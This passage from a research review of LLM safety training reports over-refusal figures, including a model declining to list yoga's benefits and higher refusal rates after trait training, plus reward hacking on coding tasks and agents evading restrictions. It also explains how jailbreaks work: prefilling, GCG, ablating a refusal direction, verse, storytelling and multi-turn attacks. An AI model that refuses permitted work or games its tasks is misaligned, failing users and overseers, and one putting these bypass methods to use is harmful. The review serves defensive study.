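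These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant.

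As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which replies were rewarded, not just on the prompts.

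The clearest evidence of spread comes from a model whose special 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, 14 of them significantly. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on misalignment questions based on the work of Betley and colleagues rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. In the opposite experiment, training without any health or science conversations still improved performance on health evaluations.

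The model trained on all the traits also refused more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats its refusal rate was 2.7%, compared with 1.5%, and this near doubling is a real drawback for users. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the prompts that neither model refused.

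A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. The researchers looked at 16 evaluations based on real user data, where this is less likely. The model improved on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points. The improvement therefore extends beyond artificial prompts, although it is smaller than the overall average of 9.1 points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the models resisted adversarial personas, which are instructions to play a harmful character. On five health and mental health evaluations, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions.

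This experiment comes closer to testing the model against attackers, but it used only three fixed persona prompts, two of them harmful. Nobody searched for prompts that would work against the trained model, as an adaptive attacker would. The lower refusal threshold and better judgement that help in unfamiliar situations may not stop someone who can keep trying new wordings.

The final test looked at harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

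| Evaluation | Fall in comparison model | Fall in trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, as the training intended, but the damage spread far less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, unlike the baseline in the other experiments, as Jagadeesh and colleagues also state in their summary on OpenAI's alignment blog. The two models therefore differed by the trait-trained model's entire reinforcement learning, and only 5% of the data used in it was beneficial-trait data.

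The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They acknowledge that the test can't show whether the protection came from the beneficial traits, because a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make existing behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the original baseline on the same bad medical advice would help separate the two explanations.

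## Studies of what changes inside the model and how long it lasts

Safety training may change a model throughout or only in how it starts its replies, and an ordinary test of whether it refuses harmful requests would not show which. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can compare a model before and after this training, and read and alter its activations as it runs.

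### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. At every position t in an answer, they measured how differently the two versions would continue:

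D_t = KL(P_chat(· | x, h_<t) ‖ P_base(· | x, h_<t))

Here x is the instruction and h_<t is the part of the harmful answer before position t. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

This is possible because the probability of a reply is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

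A base model might start its answer to the question about the neighbour's letters with "First" 50% of the time, and give usable instructions in 90% of those cases. Safety training could cut the 50% to 0.1% and leave the 90% unchanged. A test with direct requests would then find almost no harmful replies, but an attack that made the model start with "First" would still get usable instructions 90% of the time.

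Qi and colleagues also made the base models start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured effect by making a few opening phrases more likely.

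The training data does little to make a model change more than that. People who write SFT examples don't start to help with a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it rarely gets low scores for continuing one.

Attacks that change only the opening of a reply work, as they should if this account is right. In a prefilling attack, the model has to continue a reply that already has a harmful beginning. Prefilling five harmful tokens gave a 42% success rate against Llama 2 7B, and prefilling 40 raised it to 57%. The account would also explain why GCG works, since GCG usually searches for strings that make an agreeable opening likely.

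Bach, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a further cause in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). Early tokens influence the prediction of every later one, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss. The researchers argue that later tokens receive a weaker signal and stay closer to the base model. To find where the model is undertrained, they look for "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does.

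This measure is hard to interpret. If two models' probabilities differ at all, the base model will give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. The count of these tokens was highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most. The most common were punctuation and formatting. The comparison also used a base model from Llama 3.1 and a chat model from Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

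### Training on replies that start badly

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training Llama 2 7B on replies that begin with part of a harmful answer and then break off into a refusal. They computed the loss only on the refusal, so the model learned to refuse after harmful words without becoming more likely to write them. Plain SFT can use undesirable replies in this way.

The set had 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. Ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier replies, had four times the weight in the loss.

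| Attack on Llama 2 7B | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, two sets of requests | 36.5% / 65.6% | 18.4% / 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, two sets | 54.9% / 84.3% | 11.3% / 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model now stayed high far into harmful answers. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general replies fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

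Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, developed a similar method independently and called it decoupled refusal training. It has a second part that teaches the model to break off at any point. For a harmful request x, a safe reply r and a harmful reply h, the loss is

loss = −log P(r | x, h_<k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | x, h_<t)

The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length k. The second raises the probability of "sorry" at every position in the harmful reply, so a 200-token reply trains the model to stop at 200 positions instead of one.

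The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 60,000 general examples plus safety data from 3,000 harmful requests. They tested each attack with 50 to 200 requests and judged the replies by hand. The table averages results across four attacks that need only a prompt and two that need access to the model itself.

| Safety examples | ASR, prompt-only attacks | ASR, attacks with model access |
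|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

The second term accounted for most of the improvement. DPO on the same safe and harmful replies reduced the average over all six attacks only from 70.6% to 60.9%, while the full method reduced it to 8.8%. The improvement therefore depended on how the loss used the harmful replies, not only on including them.

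If the model breaks off late, the reader has already seen the first part of the harmful answer. In one family of jailbreaks, the method stopped 79 attacks that had beaten ordinary training, but in 41 of those cases the model began a harmful answer before it stopped. The model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge and everyday requests barely changed, but those tests didn't measure whether it would also break off in the middle of a harmless crime story.

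Bach and colleagues also tried to extend safety training to later tokens. They penalised the scores of base-favoured tokens in harmful replies and trained the model to imitate a version of itself that exaggerated its differences from the base model. They tested four models with prefilling attacks:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
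| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The first column shows that the weakness persisted in small open models released after Llama 2. The paper's introduction claims a 96–98% reduction in attacks across model families, but in this table only Llama 2 comes close. On Llama 2, the simpler recovery examples did almost as well, with a prefilling success rate of 0.8%. Bach and colleagues also measured a GCG success rate of 1.6% for those examples, far below the 18–19% Qi and colleagues found. These figures therefore depend heavily on how the testers run the attack.

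Preference training can also suppress harmful tokens later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces the preference data in stages and reports about three times the total suppression of harmful tokens achieved by standard DPO. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

A model can represent a text as harmful and still continue writing it, so the word "shallow" describes its output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's activations separate it more clearly from harmless text. This signal is strongest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and weak in the tokens of the reply itself.

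### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the activations that controls refusal. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points separately over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then took the direction from one average to the other.

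A difference between average activations could be a mere by-product of refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested what happened when they removed or added this direction. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tried, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it hardly affected results on most tests of general ability, which suggests that safety training had added a control largely separate from the model's other skills.

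In a test on one small model, one GCG string reduced the refusal component of harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while a random string of the same length did not.

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction stood for refusal, harm or something else. Later work has corrected the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This separation fits how the o1 models often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful and then answered it.

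*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper proposes that a shared core of features governs whether the model refuses, while other features shape the style of the refusal. A shared core could help explain why training on harmful prompts alone often makes models refuse harmless ones, though the steering experiments did not test that.

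### Toxic text in pretraining

If safety training works by adjusting how strongly a model expresses an unwanted quality, it should work better when the model represents that quality distinctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model needs enough toxic text in its pretraining data to form such a representation.

A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, where 0 means perpendicular directions and 1 means the same line. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be lower than

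√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

In a toy model that learns 12 sequences in four dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but this difference disappeared as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may represent abuse along a direction that it also uses for something else, so suppressing one would damage the other.

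They tested this by pretraining versions of the small model OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse, until the posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained on none. The researchers then applied several treatments and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

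| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the model trained with 4chan data. But with weak steering, that model was less toxic and lost less of its general ability than the clean model did with strong steering. The benefit under steering peaked at about 10% toxic text. With strong steering, GCG attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan data, compared with 46% on the clean model.

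The result is a reason not to remove every bad example from pretraining by default, especially if the developer plans to train or steer the model afterwards. A developer who will release the model without those steps has reason to remove them. The evidence comes from very small models and covers only toxicity, which is mainly a matter of tone. It doesn't show that models should be trained on instructions for making weapons, which a developer may filter out so that the model never learns them. The 4chan posts also added informal conversation and increased the total amount of text, so a control with polite forum posts would help show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity.

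### Loss of refusals under later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished chat model for a particular task can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, but training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B stayed below 3% in all three cases, so the size of the effect depends on the model as well as the task. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most refusals from both models.

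The changes under harmful fine-tuning were largest in the first few tokens, where the refusals were. The researchers therefore designed a loss that resists change there. It multiplies the usual SFT update for token t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t · [log P_chat(y_t) − log P_new(y_t)])

where P_chat is the probability under the original chat model and P_new is the current one. At the start the two are equal and w_t is 1. Once training has raised a token's log-probability by 1, w_t falls to 0.24 if β_t is 2, but only to 0.95 if β_t is 0.1. The researchers used β_t = 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest.

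With this loss, training on summaries raised Llama's harmful replies only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good as after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss also preserved most refusals under harmful fine-tuning. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could use this loss, but anyone who has the model's parameters can train with a different one.

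### Similarity between safety data and later tasks

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether the original safety examples affect how long a model keeps refusing harmful requests. They suspected that later training does more damage when its data resembles the safety data, because both then change the same parameters.

They trained base versions of Llama 2 on 52,000 general conversations plus safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama 2's chat replies. For each later task, they ranked the examples in this pool by how similar their activations were to those of the task data, then used the most similar, the least similar or a random selection. The table shows the share of harmful replies after later training on two harmless datasets, with 5,000 safety examples in each selection.

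| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, conversation summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, conversation summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Among the subsets in each row, safety training lasted best with the least similar examples, but using the whole pool worked better still. Discarding safety examples for being too similar therefore makes sense only if the size of the set is fixed. Before the later training, the 7B models gave harmful replies at almost the same rate, so their comparison is fair. The 13B models started with different average rates, 16.7% for the most similar examples and 10.3% for the least similar, so part of their larger gap existed before the later training.

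The pattern also had exceptions. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B models on harmful examples, the model with the least similar safety data did slightly worse (69.7%) than the one with the most similar (67.0%). The original developer usually can't know what tasks customers will choose. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuning service could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and offer the model whose data is least similar.

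Adding safety examples to the later training can have a much larger effect, and behaviour-aware sampling is one way to choose them. In the experiment with summaries, harmful replies from the 7B model trained on the whole pool fell from 29.7% to 2.7% when safety examples made up 3% of the later data. With general instructions, the rate fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%.

### The objective used in later training

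The choice of loss for the later task may also matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and other models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives. The objectives included SFT, DPO, inoculation prompting, SFT with a KL penalty, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They then tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt.

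With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training data, the models were about equally vulnerable whichever objective was used. Differences appeared from about 200,000 tokens, when the attack success rate rose fastest in models trained with SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the model trained with inoculation prompting was nearly as resistant to attack as the one trained with ORPO (a 9.3% attack success rate, compared with 8.7%) and solved many more of the problems (73.5%, compared with 60.0%).

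The averages over all amounts of data are less clear. On law, engineering and cybersecurity, every objective had an ASR between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of almost two points. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest average ASR, at 11.5%, although the paper describes it as protective. The training data also differed slightly, since DPO and ORPO received unsafe replies as rejected examples and SFT did not.

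The researchers also asked the models about manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic attitudes. After the longest training on mathematics, agreement with such attitudes had risen under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably under ORPO or the KL penalty. A training method can therefore affect resistance to jailbreaks and stability of character differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that the SFT term in ORPO holds the model near its earlier behaviour. Beneficial-trait training might also make good conduct last longer, though the test did not control for the amount of reinforcement learning.

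### What interior evidence can establish

Measurements inside a model are most convincing when researchers use them to explain a known failure and can then test the explanation by changing the suspected cause. Prefilling attacks worked, a token-by-token comparison suggested why, and training on examples with late refusals made the attacks less successful. The training result supports the explanation far better than the comparison alone would.

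The same reasoning can't show that a model has no other weakness. Researchers measure activations and probabilities on prompts they have chosen, and a different prompt may trigger a mechanism they did not examine. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on refusals that follow a harmful opening. Afterwards, about half of its safe replies no longer began with a refusal, so the shallow pattern had largely gone. The success rate of an attack that makes the model complete a text fell from 90.5% to 25.0%, but the rate for an attack that disguises requests as computer code barely changed, from 87.5% to 88.0%.

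## Reports from developers and testers of deployed systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading commercial models private, so outsiders can't inspect them this way. The evidence comes from what the companies publish and from tests in which outsiders send prompts and read the replies. These tests cover the whole deployed system, which usually includes separate programs that screen prompts and replies as well as the trained model.

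### What developers disclose about their safety examples

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it. An Anthropic card from February 2026 has separate results for harmful requests, harmless requests, a harder set of each, ambiguous requests and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists what the cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover, including whether an agent gets around explicit restrictions, misleads users or takes destructive actions.

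These reports describe tests. The companies don't publish the safety examples used to train their released models, or say how many there were, what share were harmless look-alikes or which kinds of attack they included. System cards tend to describe the training data in general terms, such as public web text, licensed data and synthetic data. Research papers give more detail. Kutasov and colleagues gave the sizes of their datasets for Claude, and Jagadeesh and colleagues gave the share of beneficial-trait data in their reinforcement learning, but both described experiments, not the full training process for a product.

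The results in system cards are also hard to compare between companies. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, each developer describes its safeguards in its own terms and usually compares a model with its own previous version.

### Deliberative alignment: training on reasons from a written policy

OpenAI has published outlines of two training methods that it uses in released models. Both are meant to address a weakness of labeling each prompt as either one to answer or one to refuse.

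A two-way label leaves the model to infer the rule from cases. Deliberative alignment gives it the rule itself. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), and the company used it for its o-series of reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the part of OpenAI's safety policy that applies to it. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then a reply.
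2. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples with SFT. The model now has to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new replies. It doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its real reasons.

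Nobody has to write the reasoning or the replies by hand, so the developer can produce new examples when the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1-preview, an early model in the series, with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, the safety score against the most effective tenth of attacks on each prompt was 0.84 for o1-preview and 0.22 for GPT-4o. On XSTest, o1-preview answered 97.6% of the harmless prompts and GPT-4o answered 92.4%, so o1-preview had not just become more likely to refuse. But the two models differed in much besides their safety training, and the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

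Guan and colleagues tested unseen attacks more directly by leaving all encoded and non-English prompts out of the safety data. The resulting model resisted encoded and non-English jailbreaks about as well as one trained with those prompts, although mismatched generalisation predicts that it should be vulnerable to them. But harmful requests phrased in the past tense still worked on o1-preview, because learning the policy helps only if the model identifies which part of it applies.

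### Safe-completion training: judging the reply

Binary labels also force a single decision on requests that have both good and bad uses. For example, someone who asks how to open the locks on shared letterboxes may be a landlord or a snoop, and the model can't tell which from the prompt. A model trained only to answer or refuse will either give a snoop full instructions or turn away a landlord.

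Safe-completion training drops this choice. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). In the reinforcement learning stage, judges score each reply for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = h · s

The scores below are invented, but they show how the formula treats three replies to the question about locks.

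| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for opening the lock unnoticed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How such locks work in general, and who can lawfully open one | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a very unsafe reply gets almost no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can get a reasonable reward if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative. The model no longer has to infer who is asking, but the judge still needs a policy on how much detail is too much.

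OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training with each other. It reports that safe-completion training made models more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, and that the remaining unsafe replies were less severe. On StrongREJECT, however, GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 and GPT-4o, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Safe-completion therefore seems to help mostly with ambiguous requests, and less with resisting known jailbreaks.

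### Constitutional Classifiers: a second set of good and bad examples

Developers also add guard models, or classifiers, that block harmful prompts and replies. When a new attack appears, a developer can retrain the classifier, as in rapid response, without changing the chatbot. Developers can also make the classifier strict about a few dangerous subjects without restricting others.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues began with a "constitution" for the classifiers, which lists permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. (The document on Claude's character has the same name but is separate.) A language model then wrote prompts and replies of each kind, and the researchers varied these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.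 They trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen replies as the model writes them, so it can stop a reply partway through.

The training data is therefore structured like a chatbot's safety set, with synthetic harmful examples and harmless look-alikes, and the same questions about coverage apply.

Anthropic tested Claude with and without the classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, though the 4.4% is weak evidence of how the system would perform against inventive people. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. People offered a reward by Anthropic had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier, stricter version, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach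 that works on most forbidden questions. In a public test in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past the defenses on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version. The earlier classifiers examined a reply separately from the prompt, so they could miss harm that was only apparent from both together. The new ones examine the whole exchange. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. Part of the screening uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read the chatbot's activations. This arrangement used 40 times less computing power than running the full exchange classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target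 questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model, though some attacks may have got such answers to some of the questions. Business Standard reports that OpenAI is also developing classifiers that read activations and can interrupt a reply or block the use of a tool.

The low refusal rates depend on the forbidden subject being narrow. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that sort such requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known flaws. The company deliberately set a large "safety margin", so the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some harmless ones. It can reduce this over-refusal by moving a threshold.

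Some checks only flag a conversation for later review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess each conversation straight after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures rely on the classifier's labels, they don't count harm that both models missed. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. That many errors would be unacceptable in a system that blocked users, but a review system can rank the flags by priority.

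### Claims and tests from outside the companies

Outsiders can find jailbreaks quickly even in models that were tested before release. OpenAI told SC Media that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Within a day of its release, three security companies said they had broken it. NeuralTrust used storytelling and Tenable asked questions about history, and each reported getting instructions for an incendiary weapon within three or four messages. The companies judged their own success and presented only demonstrations, so there is no failure rate to compare with OpenAI's figures.

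The third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without a protective system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. SPLX chose both the scenarios and the scoring. All three companies sell security products or testing, so alarming results are good for their business. The jailbreaks may still be real, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the scenarios were.

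The poetry study covered many more systems. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reprinted from The New York Times, reports that researchers in Italy used verse to get past the safeguards of 31 systems. The first version of their paper, *Adversarial Poetry* (2025), gives results for 25 models. When a language model turned 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse, the average ASR rose from about 8% to about 43%. For a small set of poems written by hand, it was 62%. Three open models judged the replies, and people checked a sample. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, co-founded the AI company Dexai, so this group also had a possible commercial interest.

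Rewriting a request in verse, like rewriting it in the past tense, changes only the style and leaves the request readable. Refusals learned from ordinary prose carried over poorly.

Government institutes don't sell protection, though they may have other interests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the effort required had grown. For biological misuse, finding one took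 ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

A later test by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, shows how uneven safeguards have become. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the organisation collected more than 60 published attack techniques and tested each of four models against 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 combinations chosen by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biological weapons or hacking.

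| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on those two models, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would. This is much weaker evidence about attacks outside the collection. Expert guidance raised the success rate on Grok from 6% to 77%, so results depend heavily on the choice of attacks, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. The British institute's experts could develop attacks for a particular system, which is one reason their results needn't conflict with the zero success rates here. FAR.AI also does pre-release testing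 for many developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by the organisation's leader, Adam Gleave.

Results for longer conversations are less reassuring. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded at least some of the time against every leading commercial model it tested, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lowest success rate was 7.89%, against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan similarly found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

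### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

An attack success rate counts every harmful reply equally, whether it repeats information found in any encyclopedia or helps an expert break into a power station. This difference in severity had practical consequences in 2026, when Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon had got past the model's safeguards by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair, and that the US government responded with export restrictions. Techzine considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same flaws.

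When the model returned in July, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The overall rating is zero if the first score is zero.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but today it rates zero because every scanner detects it.

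The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
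| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the overall rating, as in Anthropic's draft. The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

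The moving baseline makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for tracking whether safety training has improved. A jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, and the companies that founded the Forum make many of the models it would rate.

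### Single prompts and refusal rates

Severity ratings apply after someone has found a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) discusses tests meant to find such failures earlier. It argues that a safety claim is only as good as the test behind it and criticises two common practices.

One mistake is to treat refusals as the measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score but fails a person who needs support. In cybersecurity and biology, too, a model should often help with part of a request and withhold the dangerous details. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as writing that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". This applies the reasoning behind safe-completion training to tests.

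Testing with one prompt at a time can miss harm that only becomes clear over a whole conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, and failing the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate.

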